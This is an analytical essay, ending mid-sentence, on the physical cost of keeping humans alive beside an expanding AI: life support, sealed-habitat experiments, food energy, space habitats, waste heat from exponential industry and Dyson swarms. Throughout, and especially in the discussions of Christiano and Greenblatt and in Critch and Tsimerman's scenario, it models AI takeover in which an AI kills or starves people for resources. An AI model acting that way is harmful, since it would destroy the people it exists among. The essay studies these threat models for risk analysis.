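NASA plans its missions around an astronaut who weighs 82 kilograms. Anderson, Ewert and Keener (2018), in *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document*, list what that person takes in:

| | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.82 kg | 298 kg |
| Water, for drinking and for adding to dried food | 2.5 kg | 913 kg |
| Food, without packaging | 1.5 kg | 551 kg |

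The food contains 12.6 megajoules a day, an average of 146 watts. That is more than the usual 100 watts per person because astronauts are fairly large and exercise every day. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) gives almost the same daily requirements: at least 2.5 litres of water and an average of 3,035 kilocalories.

These supplies add up to 4.8 kilograms per person a day, or 1.8 tonnes a year. For 8.2 billion people, that makes 14 billion tonnes a year. If an AI supplied all of it fresh and threw the waste away, over fifty million years it would use a mass equal to about three-quarters of the dwarf planet Ceres.

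It would have no reason to do that, because people don't destroy the atoms they consume. The body turns food and oxygen into carbon dioxide, water and a little solid waste, and a habitat with enough energy and the right equipment can turn these back into food and oxygen. The share that a habitat regenerates instead of importing is called its closure. Any process that makes food out of carbon dioxide and water releases as much oxygen as the body later uses to burn that food, so a habitat that regrows all its food from its own waste needs no other source of oxygen.

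### Water and air on the space station

The space station now recovers 98 percent of its crew's water, NASA reports, up from 93 or 94 percent. Dehumidifiers collect moisture from breath and sweat, and a still extracts water from urine at low pressure. The still leaves a brine, which used to be waste. A newer unit puts the brine in a membrane bag and blows warm, dry air over it. Water vapour passes through the membrane into the cabin air, where the dehumidifiers collect it. Each crew member uses about a gallon of water a day, so the station now loses roughly 28 kilograms per person per year, compared with about 90 before. The brine unit was launched as a one-year trial, and *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* covers its performance after three years in operation.

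The equipment that removes carbon dioxide, makes oxygen and cleans water weighs about 135 kilograms per crew member, according to Jones's *The Impact of Lower Launch Cost on Space Life Support*. Without recycling, each person would need 7.9 kilograms of supplies and containers a day, not counting food, so the equipment weighs about the same as 17 days of supplies.

Jones allows three complete sets of spares to keep the equipment working, which brings the total to 538 kilograms. This figure assumes that engineers first redesign the least reliable parts. At the failure rates seen on the station, a Mars mission would have to carry a dozen or more spares for four of the units.

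Jones concludes that recycling is the wrong choice for a Moon base, now that launches have become cheap. Over ten years, recycling would cost about $4.6 billion per person, against $1.2 billion for sending fresh supplies. But half of the $4.6 billion is for developing and building the equipment, and almost all the rest is for operations, which Jones estimates as a percentage of the development cost. An AI housing billions of people would develop the equipment once and then copy it, so recycling would probably be cheaper per person than sending supplies.

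The station's life-support systems draw 5.3 kilowatts, according to Anderson and colleagues, and all its systems together draw about 40, excluding scientific experiments. For the crew of six at the time, that was 0.9 kilowatts per person for life support and 6.6 kilowatts per person for all systems. The total is 66 times the 100 watts that a body uses, and it doesn't include the power needed to grow food or make spare parts, which rockets bring from Earth.

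### People in sealed buildings

Soviet scientists tried to grow the food as well. In 1972 they finished BIOS-3, a sealed underground building of 315 cubic metres in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia. Its longest run kept three people inside for 180 days. Algae and crops renewed all the air, but the crew ate dried meat from stores and stored most of their solid waste without recycling it. In a 90-day run, the crops supplied 48 percent of the food. Crops grew in two of the rooms, each lit by twenty 6-kilowatt xenon lamps. With all the lamps on and three people inside, the lighting used 80 kilowatts per person.

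Biosphere 2, a glass and steel building in the Arizona desert, was far larger and used sunlight. It covers 1.27 hectares and had a small rainforest, savannah, desert and ocean, and a farm of about 2,000 square metres. Eight people lived inside for two years from September 1991. The farm gave them about four-fifths of their food. They were often hungry, and on average they lost about 16 percent of their weight.

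They also began to run out of oxygen. In sixteen months it fell from 20.9 percent of the air to about 14.5 percent, which is like moving to an altitude of 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. The air had lost more than ten tonnes of oxygen, which is more than the crew could have breathed. At NASA's rate, eight people use about three tonnes in sixteen months, and the plants should have replaced most of that.

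Jeffrey Severinghaus, Wallace Broecker and colleagues explained the loss in 1994. The builders had given the farm very rich soil, and microbes in the soil were using up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The microbes gave off carbon dioxide, which should have built up in the air and warned everyone. But the building contained a lot of bare concrete, and concrete absorbs carbon dioxide:

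CO₂ + Ca(OH)₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

The building material in the walls, which nobody had thought of as part of the ecosystem, had locked up oxygen where plants could not use it.

Joel Cohen and David Tilman, who reviewed the project in 1996, reported that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species had died out, along with all the pollinating insects. A second crew, of seven people, entered in 1994 and grew all their own food, but that mission ended after six months.

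The most complete recycling so far took place in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed building at Beihang University in Beijing. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 370-day run with four people inside at a time. They lived on 160 square metres of floor, beside 120 square metres of crops on stacked shelves. They grew 35 kinds of plants and fed the scraps to mealworms, which they ate for protein. Microbes broke down straw and faeces and returned the carbon to the air. The crew recycled all their water and oxygen and grew 73 percent of their food by dry weight. Beihang University puts the overall closure at 98.2 percent and lists the run as the longest and most closed of its kind.

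Water accounts for most of the 98.2 percent closure. Each person used 18.6 kilograms of water a day but ate only about 0.6 kilograms of food by dry weight, so importing a quarter of the food lowers the overall closure by less than one percentage point. The building also leaked 0.043 percent of its air a day, or about 15 percent over 370 days. This did little harm in Beijing, where any air that came in was breathable, but a habitat in space would have to replace the air it lost.

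The experimenters disturbed Lunar Palace 1 on purpose. They swapped the crews twice, and carbon dioxide stayed high for weeks after the first swap, partly because the second group had a faster metabolism. They stunted the wheat, and the air took weeks to recover. They also cut the power for up to four hours. With the lamps off, the plants stopped taking in carbon dioxide, and its level rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour. At that rate, air that started at 600 parts per million would pass the space station's limit of about 5,300 in 15 to 19 hours. The system recovered well from each disturbance, but the crew of a habitat this size would evidently have less than a day to restore the lights.

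| Run | People | Length | Food grown inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, one of several runs | 3 | 90 days | 48% |
| Biosphere 2, first crew | 8 | 2 years | about 80% |
| Closed Ecology Experiment Facilities, Japan | 2 | 28 days | 92–95% |
| Lunar Palace 1, first run | 3 | 105 days | 55% |
| Chinese astronaut centre, 2016 | 4 | 180 days | 55% |
| Lunar Palace 1, second run | 4 | 370 days | 73% |

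All of these habitats used power from outside, and broken pumps and lamps could be replaced. The longest run lasted two years, so nobody has been born or raised in one. These habitats are good evidence that crops can keep the air breathable for a small crew, and that people can grow most of their food in a very small space. It is much less certain that a sealed habitat would last for centuries, because slow losses like the one into Biosphere 2's concrete might take decades to become noticeable. An AI could correct for such losses by bringing in more material, so running imperfectly closed habitats near an asteroid would be safer than relying on a complete seal.

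### The power it takes to make food

Growing crops under lamps is one of the least efficient ways to make food, partly because much of the electricity becomes heat instead of light.

White potatoes are about the best of the crops that NASA has tested. Anderson and colleagues give a yield of 21 grams of edible dry matter per square metre per day, under 28 moles of photons (a mole is 6 × 10²³). Dry potato contains about 15.3 kilojoules per gram, so each square metre produces

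21 g × 15.3 kJ/g ≈ 322 kJ a day ≈ 3.7 watts

of food. One person's 146 watts therefore take 39 square metres. The LED lamps that they cite emit 1.66 millionths of a mole of usable photons for each joule of electricity, so the lighting takes

28 ÷ (1.66 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 16.9 million joules a day ≈ 195 watts

per square metre, or 7.6 kilowatts in all. Wheat produces about as much food from the same area, but in NASA's tests it had four times as much light, so a diet of wheat takes about 32 kilowatts.

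Nobody would stay healthy on either alone. One NASA menu, made almost entirely from crops, needs 65 square metres per person, including 46 for soybeans, which provide protein. It supplies only 7.7 megajoules a day. Scaled up to a full diet, it would need 106 square metres and about 25 kilowatts for LED lamps. An older growing chamber design with sodium lamps uses 2.6 kilowatts per square metre, including fans, pumps and other equipment, so the same diet would take 276 kilowatts.

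Lunar Palace 1 provides a rough check on the estimates for potatoes and for a mixed diet. Each crew member's food supplied about 100 watts. The published light levels imply that growing 73 percent of that food with LEDs of this efficiency would have taken between 4 and 11 kilowatts per person, which fits both estimates reasonably well.

Some bacteria can turn electricity into food much more efficiently than algae because they don't need light. An electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the bacteria recombine some of the hydrogen with oxygen to get the energy to build their cells out of carbon dioxide. Kyle Alvarado and colleagues calculated in 2021 that a system like this in space could turn 18 percent of its electricity into energy stored in bacteria, compared with 4 percent for algae under lamps. At 18 percent, producing 146 watts of food takes about 810 watts of electricity.

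| Source of 146 watts of food | Electricity per person | Multiple of 100 watts | For 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed crops, older chamber with sodium lamps | 276 kW | 2,760 | 2,300 terawatts |
| Wheat under LEDs | 32 kW | 320 | 260 terawatts |
| Mixed crops under LEDs | 25 kW | 250 | 200 terawatts |
| Potatoes under LEDs | 7.6 kW | 76 | 62 terawatts |
| Algae under lamps | 3.6 kW | 36 | 30 terawatts |
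| Bacteria fed on hydrogen | 0.8 kW | 8 | 6.6 terawatts |

The LED rows count only the lamps. The last row is technically realistic, but a person couldn't live on that food alone. The Finnish company Solar Foods already makes a powder from hydrogen-fed bacteria, and well over half of it is protein. Someone who ate only such a powder would get more than 500 grams of protein a day, far more than the body can safely handle. If bacteria supplied a third of the food energy and potatoes the rest, the total would be about 5.4 kilowatts. Making food chemically, without any living thing, could lower the total further. German factories made edible fat from coal during the Second World War.

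A habitat near the Sun could also let sunlight in through windows. Growing enough potatoes to feed one person would take about 6 kilowatts of sunlight, which a mirror of 4.5 square metres could collect at Earth's distance from the Sun. Running the bacteria on solar panels that convert a quarter of the light into electricity would take a little over 3 kilowatts of sunlight, about half as much. Lamps powered by solar panels would need far more sunlight than either.

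A full diet will probably take between 1 and 25 kilowatts, or 10 to 250 times the 100 watts that the argument usually starts from. For 8.2 billion people, that is 8 to 200 terawatts, while the world now uses about 20 for everything. An AI with a Dyson swarm could feed everybody, even under the old sodium lamps, with six trillionths of the Sun's output. But that fraction is above the low end of Christiano's range for the share of its resources an AI would gain by killing people.

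### Housing everyone in space

How much matter people need depends mainly on how well their habitats protect them. A bare minimum for one person can be put together from the equipment masses that Anderson and colleagues and Jones give:

- Living space of 18.4 cubic metres, the most generous of NASA's standards for a trip to Mars, inside a hull with some radiation protection: 4 tonnes.
- Growing chambers for 106 square metres of mixed crops, with an unshielded hull around them: 11.8 tonnes.
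- Recycling equipment for air and water, with three sets of spares: 0.5 tonnes.
- Power supply and cooling for 25 kilowatts: 2.1 tonnes.

That makes about 18 tonnes. The space station weighs around 420 tonnes and usually houses seven people, so it comes to 60 tonnes each.

Both are places for healthy adults to spend months or a few years. In 1975, a summer study held by NASA and Stanford University produced the Stanford torus, a design for a settlement where ordinary families could live permanently. It is a hollow wheel 1.8 kilometres across that houses 10,000 people. It turns once a minute so people on the inside of the rim feel their normal weight, and mirrors direct sunlight into it. The settlement's mass is about 10 million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes per person. Nearly all of that is a shield of slag from lunar ore, 4.5 tonnes per square metre, which blocks cosmic rays well enough for children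 and pregnant women.

Housing 8.2 billion people at that standard would take 820,000 of these wheels, with a total mass of

10⁶ kg × 8.2 × 10⁹ = 8.2 × 10¹⁵ kg

Ceres has a mass of 9.4 × 10²⁰ kilograms and the Earth 6 × 10²⁴. The wheels would use about a hundred-thousandth of Ceres, or a little over a billionth of the Earth. That much solid rock would fill about 2,700 cubic kilometres, the same order of magnitude as the 1,000 cubic kilometres that one forum participant suggested for a station with an apartment for everyone.

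| Standard | Mass per person | For 8.2 billion people | Share of Ceres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preserved brain, for comparison | 1.4 kg | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ kg | 1 in 80 billion |
| Bare minimum | 18 tonnes | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ kg | 1 in 6 million |
| Like the space station | 60 tonnes | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ kg | 1 in 2 million |
| Stanford torus | 1,000 tonnes | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ kg | 1 in 110,000 |

A person in a Stanford torus takes up about 700,000 times as much matter as a preserved brain. It would be easy to cut that down, since the shield only has to cover the outside of a habitat and large habitats have less outside for each person. Imagine a sphere that gives everyone 1,000 cubic metres and has a shield as thick as the torus's. If n people live in it, the shielding per person is

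4.5 tonnes/m² × (36π × 1,000² ÷ n)^(1/3) m²

This comes to about 100 tonnes per person for 10,000 people and 22 tonnes per person for a million. A spinning hull can only be so large, because it has to withstand its own rotation, but the shield doesn't need to spin with it.

The shield can also be made of many materials, since rock, ice, water and waste all stop radiation if there is enough of them. An AI that wanted to stockpile ore or fuel could pile it around the habitats, or dig the habitats into an asteroid it didn't plan to use for a while. The matter would still be available later, so the AI would give up mostly the hulls and the machinery.

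Even with the 1970s design, which is deliberately generous with shielding, habitats for everyone alive would take only a small fraction of the matter in one asteroid. The time an AI would need to build the first few hundred thousand habitats is probably a bigger obstacle than the matter.

### Above the minimum

These estimates assume that the AI would house everyone. An AI that wanted only to prevent extinction could keep far fewer people. Researchers studying space journeys that last many generations have estimated how many travellers a ship would need to avoid inbreeding. Cameron Smith recommended 40,000 in 2014, but Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 could be enough with careful control over who has children with whom. Four Stanford toruses would house 40,000 people and take 1/200,000 of the matter needed to house everyone, but almost everyone now alive would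 die.

Keeping people healthy is harder than keeping them alive. Low gravity weakens bones and muscles, and nobody knows whether a child can develop normally in less than Earth's gravity. Anderson and colleagues report that people feel tired and heavy-headed at carbon dioxide levels only a little over half the space station's limit. Some of these problems have known remedies, mostly more mass (a wheel big enough to spin for artificial gravity, a thicker shield) or better filters.

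Keeping people comfortable takes less water and energy than might be expected. NASA allows 3.2 kilograms of water a day for someone travelling between planets and 9.8 for a resident of a mature base, who can take showers and wash clothes and dishes. If the habitat recovers 98 percent of its water, the extra 6.6 kilograms adds only 0.13 kilograms per person to its daily losses. The average person today uses about 2.4 kilowatts of energy for all purposes, and the average American between 9 and 10. Supplying every resident at the American rate would take less energy than lighting the crops for a mixed diet.

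Work is a less obvious part of the standard of living. The older growing chamber needs about 13 hours of labour per square metre per year, so 106 square metres would keep one person busy for 27 hours a week. Anderson and colleagues also cite an estimate that crops for one person use 90 to 100 kilograms of fertiliser salts a year, of which recycling could recover more than half. Robots could do the farming, and presumably an AI that had built the habitats would have robots to spare. (These are planning values for missions of a few years. Ewert, Chen and Powell (2022) have since revised NASA's document, which exists so that engineers can compare designs using the same assumptions.)

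Keeping other species alive too would take much more material. Biosphere 2 had about 1,600 square metres for each member of its first crew. A metre of soil over that area, with shielding like the torus's, would come to roughly 10,000 tonnes per person, ten times as much as in the torus. For 8.2 billion people, this is still less than a ten-thousandth of the mass of Ceres, but it would provide only an ecosystem like Biosphere 2's, which lost most of its vertebrates within two years. Larger animals, and populations big enough to survive a bad year, need far more room.

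As the land per person grows, lighting it takes most of the power. The Arizona desert gets about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. If everyone had a hectare lit like that, the habitats would need 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or about a ninth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Sparing the Earth's sunlight would then take only about nine times as much power as the habitats, compared with more than 200,000 times as much as human bodies alone need.

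## When industry on Earth would make it too hot for people

An AI that lets people stay on Earth has to leave them a bearable climate as well as sunlight. Its industry starts out on the same planet, and almost all the energy used by its furnaces, motors and computers soon ends up as heat in the air, water or ground. Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space.

Waste heat would probably cause the first serious conflict between a growing AI industry and people. Greenhouse gases could do harm sooner. If the world's carbon dioxide emissions doubled every year for six years, they would add up to about 3.5 trillion tonnes, enough to warm the planet by about 1.6 °C on the central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But an AI can replace fossil fuels with nuclear power, which would still produce waste heat.

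### How much heat the planet can lose

The power that a warm object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so an object twice as hot in kelvin radiates 16 times as much. Earth's temperature settles where the heat going out equals the heat coming in. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance as

S(1 − A) ÷ 4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight at Earth's distance, 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share Earth reflects, about 0.3. The 4 is there because the globe has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. Q is the waste heat per square metre, T is the surface temperature and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The factor τ allows for the greenhouse effect, which keeps part of the surface's radiation from escaping.

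The first term comes to 238 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts for the whole planet. Suppose industry adds 1 percent of that, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. The outgoing radiation then has to rise by 1 percent too, which takes a rise in temperature by a factor of 1.01^(1/4), or about 1.0025. The surface now averages 288 K (15 °C), so the warming is

288 K × 0.0025 ≈ 0.7 K

or 0.7 °C. The real figure would probably be higher, because the formula leaves out the ways in which warming changes clouds, ice and water vapour. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of industrial regions in 2100 by Mark Flanner. The formula gave 0.36 °C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Over decades the feedbacks grow, and the IPCC's central estimate of them would turn 0.7 °C into about 1.8 °C.

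Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The waste heat adds 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have emitted, so it hardly affects the global climate today.

### From today's industry to boiling oceans

Energy use has to double about six times to get from 2 × 10¹³ watts to that 1 percent. Balbi and Lingam consider three levels of warming at which a planet like Earth might stop being habitable, and their formula shows how much heat each would take:

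- Warming of 6 °C takes nine doublings. In computer models by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw, a rapid rise of this size was enough for extinctions to spread from species to species until biodiversity collapsed worldwide.
- Warming of 12 °C takes ten. Large regions would then get so hot and humid that sweating could no longer cool the body, and people and most other mammals could not live there.
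- Warming of 42 °C takes twelve. Water vapour would rise high enough for sunlight to split it, and the planet would gradually lose its water to space.

So only about four doublings separate warming that people could adapt to from warming that would make much of the Earth deadly. After about 13 doublings, industry would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The surface would then average about 69 °C, and one more doubling would raise that average above the boiling point of water.

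Boiling the oceans away is a much bigger job than bringing them to the boil. They hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water at an average of about 4 °C. Each kilogram needs 0.38 million joules to reach 100 °C and another 2.26 million to evaporate:

1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 2.64 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ J

To supply that within a year, industry would need 1.2 × 10²⁰ watts, about 22 doublings from today. (The steam would raise the air pressure and so the boiling point, but this hardly changes the total.) After 44 doublings, industry would use as much power as the Sun gives off.

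### How fast an AI's industry could double

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy extended the historical growth of energy use into the future. At 2.3 percent a year, energy use grows tenfold each century. Waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in just over 400 years, and humanity would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. Murphy uses this to show that such growth has to stop. He doubts that the world economy will ever grow enough for waste heat to become a real concern, partly because past growth relied on a growing population, which few people expect to continue for centuries. An economy that can manufacture its own workers doesn't depend on human population growth.

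Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder uses the 2017 tables to calculate how fast all of them could expand together if robots did the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. People now consume about four-fifths of output. Output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

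These figures assume the technology of 2017, so an AI that invented better machines could go faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought expect an "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories copy themselves without people, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. Duckweed doubles in two or three days, so nothing in physics rules that out. But duckweed needs only light, air, water and a few minerals, while a modern factory depends on thousands of materials from all over the world. Weekly doubling probably needs the atomically precise machines of the third phase, which nobody has come close to building.

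| Waste heat on Earth | Doublings from today | Doubling every 30 years | Every 2 years | Every year | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight (+0.7 °C) | 6 | 180 years | 12 years | 6 years | 6 weeks |
| Warming of 6 °C | 9 | 270 years | 18 years | 9 years | 9 weeks |
| Warming of 12 °C | 10 | 300 years | 20 years | 10 years | 10 weeks |
| As much as all absorbed sunlight | 13 | 390 years | 26 years | 13 years | 13 weeks |
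| Enough to boil off the oceans in a year | 22 | 660 years | 44 years | 22 years | 22 weeks |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,320 years | 88 years | 44 years | 44 weeks |

The first doublings would probably be slower. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations need a lot of equipment and there are few automated factories to make it at first. If each later doubling took one to two years, waste heat would reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight after 10 to 14 years and warm the Earth by 6 °C after 13 to 20 years.

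The sea would delay the warming a little. Heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight would warm the top 70 metres of the oceans by about 0.4 °C a year, so if industry's heat output doubled every year, the temperature would lag roughly one doubling behind. Feedbacks would make each threshold arrive earlier by about as much, nearly cancelling the delay. The delay would be shorter on land, because air holds far less heat than the sea.

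The table supports Christiano's judgement, in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, that the by-products of rapid industrialisation wrecking the climate were much more important than a Dyson swarm, and more plausible. If all of industry's heat stayed on Earth, it would kill most people more than 30 doublings before industry could put a large part of a swarm around the Sun. At one doubling a year, that is more than 30 years earlier.

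### Getting rid of the heat

Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, picture the oceans "waiting to be heated up and boiled off as coolant for computation". The oceans could absorb 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules this way, but only once, because steam gives its heat back when it condenses, and the heat still has to leave the planet as radiation. If industry doubled every year, the oceans would reach that limit after about 22 doublings, nine years after industry's heat output had matched the sunlight. To radiate 10²⁰ watts steadily, the whole surface of the Earth would need to be at more than 1,000 °C.

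This heat would also be a problem for the AI. Ordinary computer chips work up to roughly 100 °C and need surroundings cooler than themselves. If people can be expected to live with at most 6 °C of warming, the AI's hardware would start to overheat only after industry had doubled about four or five more times, unless the AI used the oceans. Keeping the Earth bearable for people would therefore limit the AI to perhaps 1/32 to 1/16 of the industry it could otherwise run there.

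The AI might instead let the Earth heat up and move people into shelters, an option Greenblatt raises in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The shelters would need active cooling, which is quite easy when it is 60 °C outside and very hard at 1,000 °C.

More efficient machines would not postpone the heat for long. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their electricity into motion, as Murphy points out, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. If every task took a tenth of the energy, industry could double just over three times before it produced as much heat as before. Computers have far more room to improve, but an AI that can always use more computation would probably use the saved energy to run more.

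In Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue by Murphy, an economist asks why technology couldn't pipe or beam the waste heat away. The physicist answers that lasers and radio transmitters send out high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is the low-grade energy left over after use. Turning it into a beam would take an engine, which would itself give off waste heat. This is right for heat at room temperature, but a power station could release its heat at a much higher temperature, through glowing radiators that face the sky. At 730 °C, radiators covering an area about the size of Great Britain could emit 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, though the air would absorb some of that and the power stations would be less efficient.

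It would be simpler to let in less sunlight. Reflecting a tenth of what the Earth now absorbs would balance 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat, so industry could double about nine times without any average warming. Plants would grow in somewhat dimmer light, and some regions would still heat up more than others. The collectors of a Dyson swarm would also cast shade, eventually far too much. Reflecting a tenth of the sunlight would give the AI about three more doublings than allowing 0.7 °C of warming with no shade, which is three years at Binder's fastest rate.

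Solar power on the ground adds less heat than other energy sources because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. The panels still add some, because they are darker than what they cover. In the ideal case that Balbi and Lingam describe, panels reflect nothing and turn all the light into usable power, and the extra heat is only 30 percent of that power. Real panels add more heat for the power they supply. If they reflect a tenth of the light and convert a fifth of it, and the area reflected 30 percent before, they add about as much heat as the electricity they supply. An AI that covered the whole planet in perfect panels would warm it by about 27 °C and leave no sunlight for plants.

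### Land, air and pollution

A solar-powered industry would run short of land at about the time that a nuclear-powered one made Earth too hot for people. Murphy calculates on his blog, Do the Math, that at 2.3 percent growth, 20 percent efficient panels would cover all the land on Earth in 275 years. Making them perfectly efficient would allow another 70 years, and covering the oceans another 55. Energy use could double about eight times from today's level before 20 percent efficient panels ran out of land. Three doublings before that, they would cover an eighth of the land, more than all the world's cropland.

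An AI would presumably put solar panels in deserts first, and it could also float them on the sea. But if the area it needed doubled every year, it would go from needing an eighth of the land to needing all of it in three years, so people's fields would soon be in the way.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which people starve this way although nobody sets out to kill them. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all paid work and become most of the world's consumers. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure pays better than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines gets worse. People protest, but they have no money or political power, and the machines kill those who turn violent. Within a few years of the end of farming, most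 of the rest die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

Critch and Tsimerman present the story as one of several possibilities to avoid, and give no probability for it. The story is useful because it requires neither a sudden takeover nor energy use near the waste-heat limit. Farming could end region by region, for ordinary commercial reasons, well before the sixth doubling.

Air pollution would also grow with industry if left unchecked. The World Health Organization attributes about four million deaths a year to outdoor air pollution, even though many countries limit emissions to protect their people. Machines that don't breathe would have little reason to fit filters except to keep dust and acid off their own equipment. Filters take few resources, though. The equipment that removes sulphur from a coal plant's smoke uses around 2 percent of the plant's electricity. If cleaning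 up slowed all industry by that much, nine yearly doublings would take about two months longer.

Land and pollution are easier to deal with than heat. An AI can put solar panels in the desert, build reactors or filter its smoke, but a large enough industry on Earth heats the planet however it is run.

### Moving industry into space

A solar panel in a suitable orbit uses light that would have missed the Earth, and a data centre beside it can radiate its heat straight into space. An ideal flat radiator at 60 °C sheds about 1,400 watts per square metre, counting both sides. That is slightly more than the sunlight falling on a square metre of panel, so the radiators don't need to be larger than the panels. Industry in space can add radiators as it grows, whereas the area of the Earth that can radiate heat is fixed.

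Companies have begun to plan for this on a small scale. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) lists nine projects from the United States, China, India and Japan.

The largest is SpaceX's plan for a million satellites, which the company calls a "first step" towards harnessing the Sun's full power, according to *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) from the FCC, the US communications regulator. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. SpaceX has until 2033 to launch the first satellite, until 2035 to launch a tenth of them and until 2040 to launch them all, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

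The commercial case for these projects depends mostly on the price of a launch. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts it at roughly $1,500 per kilogram today and estimates that orbital data centres would match the cost of those on the ground at around $100. Reaching that price depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket, and by early 2026 no Starship upper stage had flown twice. Forethought considers cooling a smaller obstacle than many people assume. Light carbon-fibre radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for those on the space station, but nobody has used them at this scale. Shi and Christensen, however, count heat among the significant open questions, and note that SpaceX's filings for investors mention "unproven technologies".

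A dozen Chinese satellites already form a small computing network and have run one of Alibaba's language models, so computing in orbit works, but the amounts are still tiny. In Forethought's slow scenario, about 1,100 launches put 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit in 2031, while data centres on the ground add perhaps 100 gigawatts by 2030. Four gigawatts is 1/300,000 of the waste heat that would warm the Earth by 0.7 °C.

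An AI could not move its industry off the planet by scaling up those launches. At the same weight per watt, putting 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts into orbit would take about 330 million Starship flights, or one every second for ten years. Burning the methane for those flights would release as much heat as the industry they carried would produce in five months. Shi and Christensen also warn that scientists do not yet fully understand how large numbers of satellites burning up on re-entry would affect the atmosphere.

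The alternative is to launch a few factories and have them build the rest from material on the Moon or the asteroids. That takes far fewer rockets, and after the initial launches almost none of the heat or pollution reaches the Earth. But it is much harder than building an orbital data centre, because the factories would have to make their own spare parts, chips and solar panels.

### What would settle the timing

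Whether heat forces the AI to choose between expanding industry on Earth and keeping people alive depends on how fast industry grows in space compared with on Earth. Industry on Earth reaches 10¹⁶ watts, enough for about 6 °C of warming, after nine doublings. A space industry that starts at one gigawatt needs 23 doublings to reach the same size. If both start together and industry on Earth doubles every year, the space industry has to double in less than five months to catch up in time. If the AI launches a terawatt of equipment first, the space industry needs only 13 doublings and can take eight months for each.

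If industry in space is slower than that, the AI can let the Earth heat up, or hold its industry on Earth at the limit until industry in space can take over the growth. Holding it there would delay the AI's expansion, but only temporarily.

The first few doublings on Earth would show which of these cases was likely. If automated industry took four years to double its electricity supply, as in Binder's model, an AI would have more than a decade to set up factories elsewhere. If it took a month, that period would last less than a year, and an AI that wanted to protect the climate would have to plan before the growth began.

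Growth in space is much harder to predict, because no one has built a factory there that can make a significant part of another one. The most useful test would be to land a small factory on the Moon, measure what share of a second factory it could make from local rock and sunlight, and time how long that took. A factory that made 99 percent of its copy by weight would need a hundredth as much cargo from Earth for each new one. But if the missing 1 percent was computer chips, the supply of chips from Earth would still limit how fast the factories could multiply.

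## Earth's sunlight once a Dyson swarm is built

Once most industry has left Earth, its heat no longer builds up in the air and sea, but its solar collectors start to change how much energy reaches the planet. The effect depends mainly on where the collectors are. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth block sunlight, while those farther out absorb light that has already passed Earth's orbit and radiate some of the heat back toward Earth.

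Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, points out that a swarm has to radiate away all the energy it receives, unless some leaves in another form, such as a radio beam. A finished swarm full of computers therefore gives off as much power as the Sun, but as infrared, the invisible radiation that warm objects emit.

### Dark but not necessarily frozen

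Soares expects a Dyson swarm to leave Earth freezing in the shade. That depends on what the AI does with the energy.

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, radiating heat evenly in all directions, would emit the Sun's full 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so each square metre facing the Sun at Earth's distance would still receive 1,361 watts. A sphere's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its radius, according to *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026). It would be about 120 °C at Earth's distance and 360 °C at Mercury's. At 360 °C, less than a ten-billionth of the radiation is light that plants can use. A dark, warm disc about 46 degrees wide would replace the Sun in Earth's sky.

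Earth reflects about 30 percent of sunlight, but clouds, snow and seawater absorb nearly all infrared of this kind. The planet would therefore take in up to 340 watts per square metre of its surface, compared with 238 today. That doesn't make it warmer, because the greenhouse effect would largely stop working. Air now lets most sunlight through to the ground and holds back the infrared on its way out. If the incoming energy were infrared too, the air would stop much of it high up. If air absorbed both equally well, the surface would settle at

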